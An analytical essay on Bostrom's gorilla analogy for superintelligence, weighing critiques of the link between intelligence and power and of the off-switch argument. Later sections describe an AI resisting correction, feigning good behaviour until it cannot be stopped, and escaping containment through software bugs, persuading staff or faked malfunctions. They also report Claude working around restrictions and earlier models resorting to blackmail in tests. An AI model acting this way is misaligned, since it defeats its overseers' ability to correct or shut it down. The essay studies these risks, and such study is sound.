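# Bostrom's gorilla analogy in Superintelligence

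## What Bostrom's passage says

The gorilla analogy compares the power humans have over gorillas with the power that machines more intelligent than humans might one day have over humans. It comes from the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about how such machines might come about and what they might do. In a single sentence, Bostrom writes that gorillas' future depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's future would likewise depend on a superintelligent machine. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, have since repeated the analogy, criticized it and built longer arguments on it.

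Bostrom grew up in Sweden, and when *Superintelligence* came out he directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group he had founded at Oxford University. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile for *The New Yorker*, Khatchadourian (2015) judged that Bostrom had brought the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas that had developed on the margins of academia, and that the book was not meant to be deeply original. It became a best-seller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it, but many prominent AI researchers thought its basic views implausible or a distraction.

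Bostrom uses "general intelligence" to mean common sense together with an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of tasks. A chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else lacks it. He defines a "superintelligence" as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His "control problem" is the problem of how to control what a superintelligence would do.

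Readers sometimes confuse the gorilla sentence with "The Unfinished Fable of the Sparrows", which Bostrom prints before the preface. In the fable, a flock of sparrows, tired of building nests, decides that an owl would make a fine helper and flies off to look for an owl egg. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, objects that they should first learn how to tame an owl. Two or three birds stay behind to work on this and find it very hard without an owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the ending open. The fable is about the sparrows' choice to bring in an owl before they know how to tame it. The gorillas never chose to bring in humans, and Bostrom uses them to describe a weaker party's position once a stronger one exists, however that came about.

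### The reasoning in steps

Bostrom takes three short paragraphs to reach the gorillas. Laid out in order, his reasoning is this:

1. Humans owe their dominant position on the planet to capabilities of the brain that other animals lack. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws.
2. The human advantage in general intelligence was modest, but it led to language, technology and complex social organisation, and it compounded as each generation built on the work of the one before.
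3. If people some day build machine brains that surpass human brains in general intelligence, the resulting superintelligence "could become very powerful".
4. The fate of gorillas now "depends more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves". In the same way, humanity's fate "would depend on the actions of the machine superintelligence".

The first half of the passage describes history, and the second half uses that history as evidence for a forecast. If a modest lead in general intelligence gave one kind of ape power over all the others, another lead might do the same for a machine. Bostrom does not defend the link between intelligence and power in the preface, but he makes a fuller case for it in chapter 6.

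The wording deserves some attention, because Bostrom says a page later that he placed each "might", "may" and "probably" in the book deliberately.

The preface uses "superintelligence" for a machine that surpasses human brains in general intelligence. In the body of the book, Bostrom defines it more strictly, as greatly exceeding human performance in nearly everything. A machine slightly better than a person at learning and planning would meet only the first definition. Bostrom thinks this difference would not last long, because he expects machines to pass quickly through the human level, and he spends a chapter on how fast that might happen. Someone who expects a long plateau near the human level has less reason to accept the forecast as it stands.

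Bostrom also moves from saying that a superintelligence "could" become very powerful to saying that our fate "would" depend on it. Strictly, the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a machine that could become powerful might not, and then humanity's fate need not depend on it. The simplest fix is to add a condition, so that our fate would depend on the superintelligence if it did become very powerful. This makes the conclusion safer but weaker, because much now depends on how likely the superintelligence is to become that powerful, and Bostrom doesn't estimate that in the preface.

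Another way to repair the argument weakens it less. Someone who can take power at will already controls the weaker party's fate, even if they choose not to take it. A group of gorillas that nobody hunts is still alive partly because people who could hunt it don't. On this reading, "could" is enough to support "would", provided that the machine could become powerful by its own decision. If it needed human help, such as money, factories or network access, a good part of the decision would still be up to people.

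Bostrom also says that gorillas' fate depends *more* on humans than on gorillas, but only that humanity's fate would depend on the machine. The construction "as the gorillas, so our species" plainly implies "more" in the second half too. Without it, the claim could be very small and the analogy would be pointless, since humanity's fate already depends on the few governments that hold nuclear weapons, and on the sun. So the analogy is about a group whose future depends more on another group's choices than on its own.

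The gorilla analogy does not imply that humanity controls its own future now. In a question-and-answer piece for Oxford University Press (2014), two months after the book appeared, Bostrom wrote that the human species "has never been in control of its destiny". Different groups pursue their own, often conflicting aims, and technology and the economy develop from this with little coordination. He compared humanity to a school bus full of quibbling children, accelerating down a mountain road. If that is right, a superintelligence would make the future depend mainly on its own choices, rather than on those of many humans who were not thinking about the fate of the species.

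### Where the danger comes in

In the gorilla sentence, Bostrom says that humanity's fate would depend on the actions of a superintelligence. He does not say that the superintelligence would be hostile or that humanity would die out. An infant's fate also depends more on its parents than on itself, and the infant is usually much better off for it. The gorillas' fate depends on the rangers who guard them as well as the poachers who kill them. A person could accept all four steps and still expect a superintelligence to look after humanity extremely well.

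Bostrom turns to the danger in the next paragraph of the preface, but first he names an advantage. "We do have one advantage: we get to build the stuff." Gorillas had no say in what humans would be like, whereas people will have a say in what the machines are like. In principle, Bostrom writes, people could build a superintelligence that protects human values, and they would have strong reason to try.

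He weighs two difficulties against this advantage. The control problem "looks quite difficult", and there will apparently be only one chance to solve it. Once an unfriendly superintelligence existed, it would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences, and "our fate would be sealed". This claim is much stronger than the one about gorillas, but it applies only if the superintelligence is unfriendly, and the four steps give no reason to think that it would be. Bostrom argues for that separately, in chapters on what a superintelligence would want and on whether doom is the default outcome. Russell and Ngo also have to add a claim about the machines' goals in their later versions.

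Bostrom's argument relies heavily on our having only one chance. If people could build a superintelligence, notice that it had turned out badly and switch it off, their dependence on it would be temporary, and they would regain the builders' advantage with every attempt. Bostrom's pessimism about control depends on the further claim that a superintelligence would resist correction and succeed. Of the claims in the preface, this one goes furthest beyond what the gorillas can illustrate.

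Bostrom says the book does not argue that a big breakthrough in artificial intelligence is near or that anyone can predict precisely when one will happen, though he thought it "somewhat likely" that superintelligence would arrive sometime this century. He also warns that many of the book's points are probably wrong, and that he has probably missed considerations important enough to overturn some or all of his conclusions. But he thinks the alternatives in the literature are substantially worse, including the default view that people can safely ignore the prospect of superintelligence for now.

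### Other tellings

Alan Turing (1951) compared thinking machines with animals decades before *Superintelligence*, in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for BBC radio. He asked where humans would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. Even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he thought that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He likened this to the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us, which nobody worries about because pigs and rats have shown so little sign of getting cleverer. He thought machines were a closer prospect, within the next thousand years if at all. Turing's animals stand for the newcomer that overtakes humanity, whereas Bostrom's gorillas stand for humanity after something has overtaken it. In this talk, Turing dwells on humanity's loss of standing.

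Bostrom told the story differently in a January 2015 interview with the American broadcaster NPR, available as KVPR's *Experts Petition To Keep Computers On Humanity's Side* (2015). He said that neither muscles nor claws explain why the fate of the gorillas is "in our hands", and that machines that exceeded human intelligence "could be very powerful relative to us". He did not go on to say that our fate would depend on them. He said he saw no danger at present. When the host asked why people couldn't just pull the plug, Bostrom agreed that today they could, but said that a machine as smart as a human being could anticipate this and take countermeasures.

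The same interview gives a reason why control might be hard. A programmer could give a machine the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible, but in 2015 nobody knew how to give it the goal of maximising justice, love, or anything else that people find meaningful.

In a TED talk from the same year, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom (2015) used chimpanzees in place of gorillas. He compared the ape Kanzi, who had learned some 200 word-symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten, and attributed the difference between them to relatively minor changes in the brain. He said that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, yet its fate depends far more on what humans do than on what chimpanzees do. Once superintelligence exists, humanity's fate "may depend on what the superintelligence does". This wording uses "may" rather than the stronger "would",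 and is probably the easiest version of the claim to defend.

The book's publicity changed other words. Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) page describes the human advantage as "we get to make the first move", a phrase Bostrom also used on NPR. Moving first is a different advantage from building the stuff, because a builder decides what the machine will be like, whereas a player with the first move already faces an opponent. A launch notice from the Oxford Martin School (2014) replaced the gorillas with "many animal species", which broadens the claim but omits the close relative whose brain differs only slightly from ours.

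Early readers changed the passage's meaning as well as its wording. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser, in a 2014 post for NPR's blog 13.7 Cosmos & Culture, wrote that the survival of gorillas depends on our goodwill, and asked whether our own fate would come to depend on the goodwill of the new machines. Bostrom had written about actions. People can destroy a gorilla's forest for timber or farmland without bearing gorillas any ill will, and a machine might harm humans just as incidentally. It might also treat them well without feeling anything. Gleiser's version makes the machine's attitude decisive, so it leaves out the case in which the machine has no real attitude toward us.

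Khatchadourian's profile shifted the comparison towards outcomes. He wrote that Bostrom's fears, in their simplest form, are evolutionary, because a smarter competitor might outmatch humanity. He reported that Bostrom sometimes pointed to the different paths of people and gorillas, with one species dominating the planet and the other "at the edge of annihilation". Bostrom may well have said this in conversation, but the preface sentence is about who has power, not how humans have used it. In June 2016 Tim Adams of *The Observer*, in an interview excerpted in Afflictor's *An Inferior Intelligence Will Always Depend On A Superior One*, wrote that such a one-sided relationship is "never going to end well". He was referring to the Cincinnati zoo, where staff had just shot a gorilla named Harambe after a small boy got into his enclosure. The case fits Bostrom's own wording better than it fits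 Adams's moral. Harambe's keepers wished him no harm, and his dependence on them ordinarily kept him fed and safe, but it also meant that humans decided what happened when his interests conflicted with a child's.

Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, traces the analogy to the NPR interview, about half a year after it appeared in the book, and complains that it gives the listener "a picture of helplessness" instead of reasoning. He asks which capacities would produce that relation between humans and a machine, and how they would turn into power over people who might resist. This is a fair criticism of the few sentences Bostrom spoke on the radio. In the preface, Bostrom at least names what he thinks produced the relation between humans and gorillas: a modest advantage in general intelligence, and the language, technology and social organisation that grew out of it.

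## Does intelligence explain human power over gorillas?

Bostrom's forecast starts from the claims that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that this is because humans are more intelligent. The first claim is fairly easy to check by counting gorillas and looking at what kills them. The second is harder to check because humans differ from gorillas in other ways too.

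### How far gorillas depend on humans

There are two species of gorilla, eastern and western, each with two subspecies. *The Precarious Existence of Critically Endangered Gorillas* (Levy, 2026) describes both species as critically endangered, but some subspecies are doing much better than others.

Mountain gorillas, one of the two eastern subspecies, live in the Virunga volcanoes, where Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet, and in Uganda's Bwindi forest. When the primatologist Dian Fossey began studying them closely in the 1960s, their numbers were collapsing. Herders drove livestock into their habitat, and other people cleared the forest for charcoal and farmland. Snares set for antelope and buffalo also caught gorillas, and poachers hunted gorillas for meat, trophies and the pet trade. The World Economic Forum (2018) puts the low point at 1981, when trackers counted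 242 animals. Fossey did not expect the subspecies to survive until 2000.

The latest complete total is 1,063 mountain gorillas, combined from two surveys. UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise* reports 604 in the Virungas in 2015–2016 and, separately, at least 459 in Bwindi and the adjoining Sarambwe reserve in 2018. The Bwindi figure was up from 400 in 2011, growth of about 2% a year.

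Some accounts make the recovery look faster than it probably was. allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (2026) compares the 1,063 with about 300 in 1990. That would take growth of 4 to 5% a year for more than 25 years, over twice the rate at Bwindi, so the older figure probably covers only one of the two populations. The 1981 count probably covers only the Virungas, since Fossey worked there. If so, the population there grew by a little under 3% a year over about 35 years, reaching 604 in 2015–2016, two and a half times the 1981 count. That is still a remarkable recovery for an animal that breeds as slowly as a gorilla.

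People had changed in those decades, and nothing suggests that the gorillas had changed much. Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) quotes Joward Baluku, a Ugandan wildlife official, who gives some of the credit for the population's growth to schemes that share money from gorilla tourism with nearby communities. In 2018 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the standard list of threatened species, moved mountain gorillas from "critically endangered" to "endangered". Preliminary data from a new census show further growth. People also limit this growth, because Bwindi's gorillas are multiplying in a forest that is not getting any bigger, as ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out* (2026) points out.

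Grauer's gorillas, the other eastern subspecies, live in the eastern Congo, and there is no reason to think they are less intelligent than mountain gorillas. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* describes substantial declines across much of their range over two decades in which mountain gorillas increased. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *New Study Offers Hope for Critically Endangered Gorillas* raised the estimate of their number from 3,800 to 6,800, and lists armed insecurity and human incursion into their forests as continuing pressures. The higher figure came from surveying places that researchers could not reach before. The population itself had not grown, according to the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund's *New study suggests there may be more Grauer’s gorillas than previously estimated*, and the researchers put its decline at roughly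 60%. So one group of apes declined while a very similar group grew, and much of the difference lies in what the people around them were doing.

The rarest subspecies is the Cross River gorilla of Nigeria and Cameroon, with fewer than 250 animals left. WAEN's *Cross River Gorilla Population Shows Recovery Signs in New Survey* (2026) reports a 12% rise over five years in the number of individuals surveyors could identify. The increase might be due to population growth or better camera traps.

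Ebola deaths among western lowland gorillas, by far the most numerous gorillas, are the main evidence that humans don't control everything that happens to gorillas. Gavi's *Are gorillas in the DRC at risk amid the human Ebola outbreak?* reports that Ebola killed about 5,000 of them in one study area around the Lossi sanctuary, in the Republic of Congo, in 2002–2003. That was between 90 and 95% of the gorillas there. Nobody chose these deaths, and researchers still don't know which animal harbours the virus between outbreaks. In May 2026 the Congolese health ministry announced another outbreak, of a type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. Nobody had reported a sick gorilla by mid-June, but if a single mountain gorilla caught the virus, projections show less than 20% of the population still alive 100 days later.

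Bostrom's claim that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves is true. Ebola limits human power over gorillas, but this doesn't count against the claim, which compares human influence with the gorillas' own. *A park famed for rare gorillas gears up to fight Ebola* (Emanuel, 2026) describes how rangers in the Virungas set up checkpoints to screen visitors for the virus. Gorillas can't do anything similar for themselves. A gorilla in a remote forest does decide where to feed and when to move on, on most days without human influence, but the claim is about whether there will still be a forest and a population in fifty years, and the gorillas' own decisions have very little effect on that.

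### Bostrom's explanation

In the preface, Bostrom attributes human power over gorillas to a modest advantage in general intelligence. He explains how at the start of chapter 6, on the powers a superintelligence might have. Human brains, he writes, have "a slightly expanded set of faculties compared with other animals". The extra intelligence lets people transmit culture more efficiently, so knowledge and technology accumulate from one generation to the next. Enough has now accumulated for space flight, hydrogen bombs, genetic engineering and factory farms.

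Bostrom adds that, by one estimate, humans appropriate 24% of the planet's net primary production, which is roughly the plant matter that grows each year after the plants have met their own energy needs. In an endnote he warns that estimates run from 3% to over 50%, mostly because researchers define the terms differently, so the exact figure is weak evidence. But even 3% is large compared with the share of the world's living matter made up of humans and the organisms they keep, which he puts at under 0.1%.

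The endnote also helps clarify what "dominant" means. Humans dominate by land use, with croplands and pastures covering about 35% of ice-free land. They don't dominate by mass, since ants outweigh them by a factor of between three and thirty. Land use is the kind of dominance that matters to a gorilla because it determines what happens to the forest.

A toy calculation shows how a slight difference in brains could have such large effects. Suppose that each generation makes one new discovery and forgets some of what it inherited. If it keeps half of its inheritance, its stock of knowledge never exceeds two discoveries. If it keeps 90%, the stock levels off at ten, and if it keeps 99%, at a hundred. A small improvement in learning and teaching, from 90% to 99%, therefore gives the species ten times as much knowledge. Real cultures are far more complicated, and the calculation leaves out the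 fact that knowledge makes further discoveries easier.

To explain the gorillas' position, Bostrom needs to claim only that a difference in brains led to the difference in power between two kinds of ape. His forecast about machines depends on the more general claim that greater intelligence tends to bring greater power. Several critics accept the first claim but doubt the second.

### Mice and moths

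Among other animals, intelligence and power don't seem to be correlated at all. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls the comparison between humans and other apes "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but the fate of mice has never depended on chimpanzees. Katja Grace and her co-authors make the same objection with elephants and moths in AI Impacts' wiki page *Second species argument for AI x-risk*. They add that a calculator is better than every human at arithmetic but has no power over anyone. Bostrom can easily answer the calculator example, because a calculator has no general intelligence in his sense, but the mice and moths are difficult for him to explain.

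His account doesn't rule out the reply that power over other species may begin only once a species can keep and build on what its ancestors learned. Below that threshold, each generation starts roughly where its parents did, and a cleverer animal is only better at things like finding food or avoiding predators. Chimpanzees and mice are both below it, so chimpanzees' greater intelligence gives them no power over mice. Humans are the only living species to have got well past it.

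This reply still explains the gorillas' position, but it limits what the comparison can show. If power depends on passing a threshold, the history of humans and gorillas is evidence about what happens when a species passes it, and much weaker evidence about what happens when something already past it becomes more intelligent. Matthew Gray offers some evidence on the second question in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. He observes that human dominance over other species has grown quickly as people have learned more, and that small differences in technology have often given one human group a decisive advantage over another. Both observations suggest that more knowledge brings more power even far above the threshold, but they concern changes in what people knew while their brains stayed much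 the same.

### Brains or culture?

The most serious rival explanation is that human power comes from cooperation and cumulative culture (the knowledge and technology that each generation inherits and adds to) rather than from the individual brain. Carlsmith raises it in a footnote, where he writes that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He cites Joseph Henrich's work on how badly people struggle when they can't learn from a culture. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made much the same point in a 2016 talk, *The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He said that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make microchips again.

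Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, develops this into an argument against the whole comparison. He grants that humans do better than chimpanzees on a wide range of mental tasks, but notes that chimpanzees have better working memory and can beat people at some video games. He thinks the important differences are that humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from one another, and cooperate closely within their own groups. He argues that a human brain doesn't achieve much on its own, and that people changed the world by sharing information among many brains and building up books, tools and machines.

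Vinding's best evidence is the timing. He argues that the great leap in human abilities came between early humans and modern ones, not between chimpanzees and early humans. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics or physics as people do today, but nobody could teach them. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time it had far less control over the future of gorillas than it has now. Human power grew enormously while the brain stayed roughly the same, so differences between brains can't explain that growth.

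Brain differences can still explain why the growth in power happened to humans and not to gorillas. The useful comparison is between different brains in the same culture. Kanzi, the ape who learned 200 word-symbols, grew up among people who worked hard to teach him. Most human children in similar company learn thousands of words and can go on to learn whatever their teachers know. Both had access to human culture, but only the children had brains that could absorb most of it. Human power over gorillas therefore required both culture and a brain capable of absorbing it and adding to it.

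Bostrom's account already includes both intelligence and culture, since the small human advantage in intelligence matters only because it lets culture accumulate. Vinding's objection is stronger against a cruder version, in which humans outwit gorillas one against one. It also raises the question of what "general intelligence" covers. Bostrom's definition includes learning, but not obviously a willingness to cooperate and to copy one's neighbours. If those habits explain much of human power, the gorillas' position owes less to human reasoning and planning than the preface suggests. A machine that surpassed people only at reasoning and planning would then also lack part of what made humans powerful.

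Carlsmith answers in another footnote that artificial agents can also form groups and make technology. Gray goes further, arguing that software can copy itself, so a company with one artificial Einstein could soon have many, and whatever one learned could pass quickly to the others. They could also start with everything humans have written down instead of building a culture from nothing.

Teamwork of this kind would not by itself amount to power. Suppose a researcher had dozens of AI agents write a long mathematical proof, and the agents split up the work and drew on published mathematics. Their success would show that machines can divide up a long intellectual job and build on inherited knowledge, but not that they could gain power over anyone, since a person would have set the task and directed the work.

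Carlsmith lists the role of groups, technology, culture and economic exchange among the ways his own case for caution about agents more intelligent than humans might mislead. This seems right. Better brains and everything they made possible have always occurred together, so we can't tell from the history of humans and gorillas how much of our power came from each.

### Cats, emus and rats

Cegłowski argues instead that cleverness often fails against animals even today. If Einstein wants to put his cat into a carrier and the cat doesn't want to go, his physics won't help him. He will have to use force, and the cat can put up a decent fight. Cegłowski says groups do no better, citing the Australian campaign against emus in the 1930s. Soldiers went after the birds with machine guns mounted on trucks to help struggling farmers, but the emus scattered into the countryside and the army failed.

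Gray replies that Einstein could train the cat if he had the time, and that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and later with traps, poison and birth control.

A simpler reply is that losing a contest is different from losing control of a species' future. Even if Einstein can't get his cat into the carrier, the cat still lives in his house and eats what he buys. Emus could dodge machine guns, but they had no say in how much of Australia became farmland. An angry silverback could seriously hurt an unarmed person, but people could still fell its forest or fence it off.

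Even so, Gray's rats are a more awkward example than he allows. People have wanted to be rid of rats for thousands of years, and there are still a great many. He thinks people could probably engineer a disease to kill them all if they weren't worried about the side effects, but nobody has done it. Gorillas are far more intelligent than rats but much easier to wipe out, because they are large and few, breed slowly and need forest. The degree of dependence therefore varies with the hardiness of the weaker side as well as the gap in intelligence, and Bostrom chose a weaker side that is not hardy.

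### Surviving and controlling

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally drive less intelligent ones extinct. They know of no case except those that humans have caused, and they cite the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, as an example of the reverse. Plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which is believed to have contributed to a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues also argue that species form a web in which they depend on one another, rather than a ladder with a top and a bottom.

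They are right about extinction, and the gorilla analogy is not a law that more intelligent species eliminate less intelligent ones. But Bostrom's sentence is about whose actions determine the future. The Devonian plants killed many animals without controlling any, because no plant could have noticed the damage and decided to stop. People can decide whether to log a forest or patrol it, as the history of the mountain gorillas shows. Humans and gorillas do depend on each other, but very unequally. Some Ugandan communities would lose income if the gorillas vanished, whereas the gorillas could die out if those communities turned against them.

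Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions whether general intelligence is good even for the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years without it, about 1,500 times as long as humans. In past mass extinctions the survivors tended to be small animals with broad diets, and intelligence isn't among the traits researchers link to survival. Humans have already invented several ways to destroy themselves, and Klotz thinks no other species has done this. He concludes that the 300,000 years humans have existed is far too short a time to show that general intelligence helps a species last.

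None of this conflicts with Bostrom's explanation, and Klotz accepts that humans are ecologically dominant and that general intelligence confers "extraordinary instrumental power". Humans may not survive even though they control far more than the horseshoe crab, which survives without controlling anything. If humans destroy themselves, for instance in a nuclear war, many gorillas could die too, which is another way the gorillas' fate depends on human actions.

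Klotz also cites a finding that mammals with larger brains run a greater risk of extinction, because large brains go with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Gorillas are large-brained mammals, and they are slow to replace those killed by poachers or viruses. Their own intelligence is therefore probably part of the reason they are much more vulnerable to humans than rats are.

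## Does the relation carry over to humans and machines?

Even if intelligence, together with the culture it makes possible, gave humans their power over gorillas, a more intelligent machine might not gain the same power over humans. Humans are in a different position from the gorillas because they would build the machine and already have language, science and technology. Some critics also doubt that "more intelligent" is definite enough to support a forecast about power.

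### Designing the newcomer

Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution that produced humans, whereas people will control many parts of the process that produces intelligent machines. Carlsmith thinks this difference matters more than his own example of the chimpanzees and the mice. Bostrom had this advantage in mind when he wrote that "we get to build the stuff".

In a footnote, Carlsmith adds that it is a further question whether this control will be enough to get the outcomes people want. He finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". Developers set up a process that adjusts a modern AI system until it scores well on some measure, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. This is much as natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants. But humans evolved to want many things besides descendants, and they invented contraception.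 Similarly, a developer who chooses the measure doesn't choose everything the system will do.

Carlsmith points out that people have designed other agents by breeding animals and modifying their genes. But none of those animals can learn or plan as well as a person, so a breeder who gets a bad-tempered dog can try again with the next litter. Nobody has experience doing this with something more intelligent than the breeder.

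Two reports by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggest that developers have real but incomplete control over current systems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases in which Claude acted in ways its developers had not intended, sometimes by working around a restriction. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. In the second report, published on its research blog, the company reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in tests where earlier models had resorted to blackmail, but described other cases of models acting against a user's instructions.

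Developers have found faults in their models and trained them out, which gorillas never did with humans, so even this partial control puts developers in a much better position than the gorillas. But they found these faults by looking at what the models had already done. That is enough while mistakes are small and developers can try again. Bostrom worries that a superintelligence would not allow another attempt, and we can't learn whether he is right from incidents with minimal impact.

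A few companies train the most capable models, and most people have very little say in how they do it. For everyone else, the builder's advantage depends on the companies' judgement and on what governments require of them.

Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and typographer, predicts in *Domination* that a machine able to dominate people will emerge without anyone engineering it, and that it will be pervasive and opaque by the time anyone notices. If he is right, the difference between people and gorillas mostly disappears, because people, like gorillas, will not have designed what can dominate them. But companies are deliberately trying to build such machines, and Butterick gives little argument for his prediction and says that he doesn't speak with any authority on the subject.

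### The off switch

People who build a machine can also keep a way of turning it off. In his 2015 TED talk, Bostrom gave two reasons why this might not work. The first is that a system may be hard to switch off once people rely on it: "where is the off switch to the Internet?" The second is that an intelligent adversary can anticipate threats and plan around them. Chimpanzees and Neanderthals "certainly had reasons" to switch off humanity but never did, and a superintelligence would be much better than humans at anticipating such threats and planning around them.

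The chimpanzees are a poor example here because they never controlled anything early humans needed and presumably never suspected that humans would become a threat. People, by contrast, own the chips, buildings and power stations that AI systems run on, and Turing was already talking about turning off the power in 1951. A closer comparison would be a troop of chimpanzees that fed the first humans and could have stopped. Much would then depend on whether the humans learned to find their own food before the chimpanzees saw a reason to stop feeding them.

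Bostrom's point about adversaries doesn't depend on the comparison with chimpanzees. If a machine wanted to stay on, and could foresee that people would switch it off for behaving badly, it would have a reason to behave well until they could no longer do so. In the talk, Bostrom also lists ways a machine might get out of a sealed computer. It might find a bug in the software, talk an employee into handing over account details, or pretend to malfunction so that the programmers open it up. His conclusion, that we shouldn't be confident we have this under control, is modest and hard to dispute.

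His first answer applies even if the AI is not an adversary and has no wish to keep running. A hospital or an electricity grid that came to run on AI would be hard to run without it. People could still turn the system off, but would rarely think it worth the disruption.

Bostrom doesn't expect any box or off switch to control a superintelligence forever. He hopes people will build one that shares human values, and he said he was fairly optimistic that they could work out how. So he too relies on the fact that humans, unlike gorillas, can design what comes after them.

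### A leap that happens only once

The next objection is about how far ahead of people a machine could get. Vinding argues that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". He says humans have a symbolic language for representing and developing complex ideas, while chimpanzees have none. Humans also have cumulative technology, whereas other animals at most shape simple tools.

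He says both steps can happen only once. Physicists can already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a more intelligent machine could improve the predictions only slightly, a much smaller advance than going from no physics to physics. Biologists have already discovered evolution by natural selection. A machine might harvest more energy and store more information than people do, but people do more of both every year.

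Vinding infers that a superintelligence would be less mysterious to people than people are to chimpanzees. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to the suggestion that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson says that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People can think abstractly, and they know enough about minds in general to understand much about minds more capable than their own. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who imagines that our descendants have turned the whole solar system into a single computer. People can already calculate how much computing it could do in the sun's lifetime, and they know that the speed of light would delay its messages to other stars.

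This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a superintelligence would be beyond human understanding, but understanding a stronger party doesn't give anyone control over what it does. A casual chess player knows all the rules, can follow a book on strategy, and can predict with great confidence that the world champion will win, but none of this helps the casual player beat the champion.

Humans may also come to understand a machine's work too late for the understanding to be useful. This could happen in mathematics, where AI systems have become very strong and a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. Suppose the checker accepts a long proof that a machine has written. Mathematicians then know that the theorem is true and understand what it says, but it may be months before anyone can explain why it is true. If the machine writes a hundred more proofs in those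 months, mathematicians fall further behind, even though they could understand any one of the proofs. Hanson would be right that they can understand the machine's work in principle, but they would still have to take most of it on trust.

Understanding does help people foresee danger. They can discuss what a superintelligence might do before anyone has built one, and can decide to build it differently or not at all, whereas gorillas couldn't discuss what humans might do to them a thousand years later. Vinding's argument therefore supports the builder's advantage more than it supports the claim that a superintelligence would lack power.

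It is also hard to be sure that no leaps are left. A gorilla could not have identified symbolic language as an ability it lacked, and people might be missing something in the same way. Vinding's argument is stronger if he claims only that we know of no further leap.

Gray's point about small differences in technology between human groups suggests that one side can gain power over another without a qualitative leap. The difference between a musket and a spear is "merely quantitative" in Vinding's sense, but it still determined which group ruled the other.

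#### The chess example

Vinding uses chess to argue that the best humans may already be fairly close to the limit of what is possible. The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts their results against each other. A beginner has a rating of about 300, a novice about 800 and an "Expert" 2000 to 2199. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882, the highest rating of any human. The best possible machine would have a rating of about 3600, according to estimates.

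A player's expected score against a stronger opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where D is the difference between their ratings, a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. For Carlsen against the best possible machine, D is 718. The power of ten comes to about 62, so his expected score is 1/63, or about 1.6%. In a hundred games he could expect something like three draws and ninety-seven losses.

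Vinding calls this distance "quite small", because the distance from a beginner to Carlsen is more than three times as great. He is arguing against a picture that Bostrom also used in his TED talk, in which AI takes many years to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee and then the village idiot, and "a few moments later" surpasses Edward Witten. In chess, by contrast, computers first beat a novice in the 1950s and took until 1997 to beat the world champion, by which time their hardware was a million times more powerful. If other abilities are like chess, people will have a long time to watch machines cross the human range and to correct their mistakes.

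As an argument about power, the example works against Vinding. By the same formula, an Expert rated 2100 would score about 1% against Carlsen, so Carlsen would do about as badly against a perfect machine as an Expert would against him. In chess, the equivalent of dependence would be losing nearly every game, and it makes little difference to the loser that a beginner would do even worse.

Calling any such gap small is also a problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good scale on which each added unit means the same improvement, as each added degree Celsius means the same warming. Elo points predict who will win, but we can't infer from them whether 700 points near the top represent less skill than 2,500 points lower down.

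Vinding acknowledges that chess is a limited game and doesn't represent all the abilities that matter. Nobody can do better than perfect play in chess, but nobody knows of a similar limit for inventing things or persuading people. Chess also gives both players the same pieces, whereas people would start with nearly all the factories, money and armies. A chess champion who has to play without a queen can lose to a much weaker player, so a machine would probably need a larger advantage in ability than the chess numbers suggest, at least until people began handing those resources over to it.

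### More intelligent at what?

Brock objects to an earlier step in the comparison, complaining that people who use it treat intelligence as a quantity that someone can pour into a vessel "until it becomes our master". He says they assume, without argument, that a machine that is better at a task is generally smarter, and that a generally smarter machine can pursue a future of its own choosing. He wants anyone who ranks humans and machines to say what they are ranking them on.

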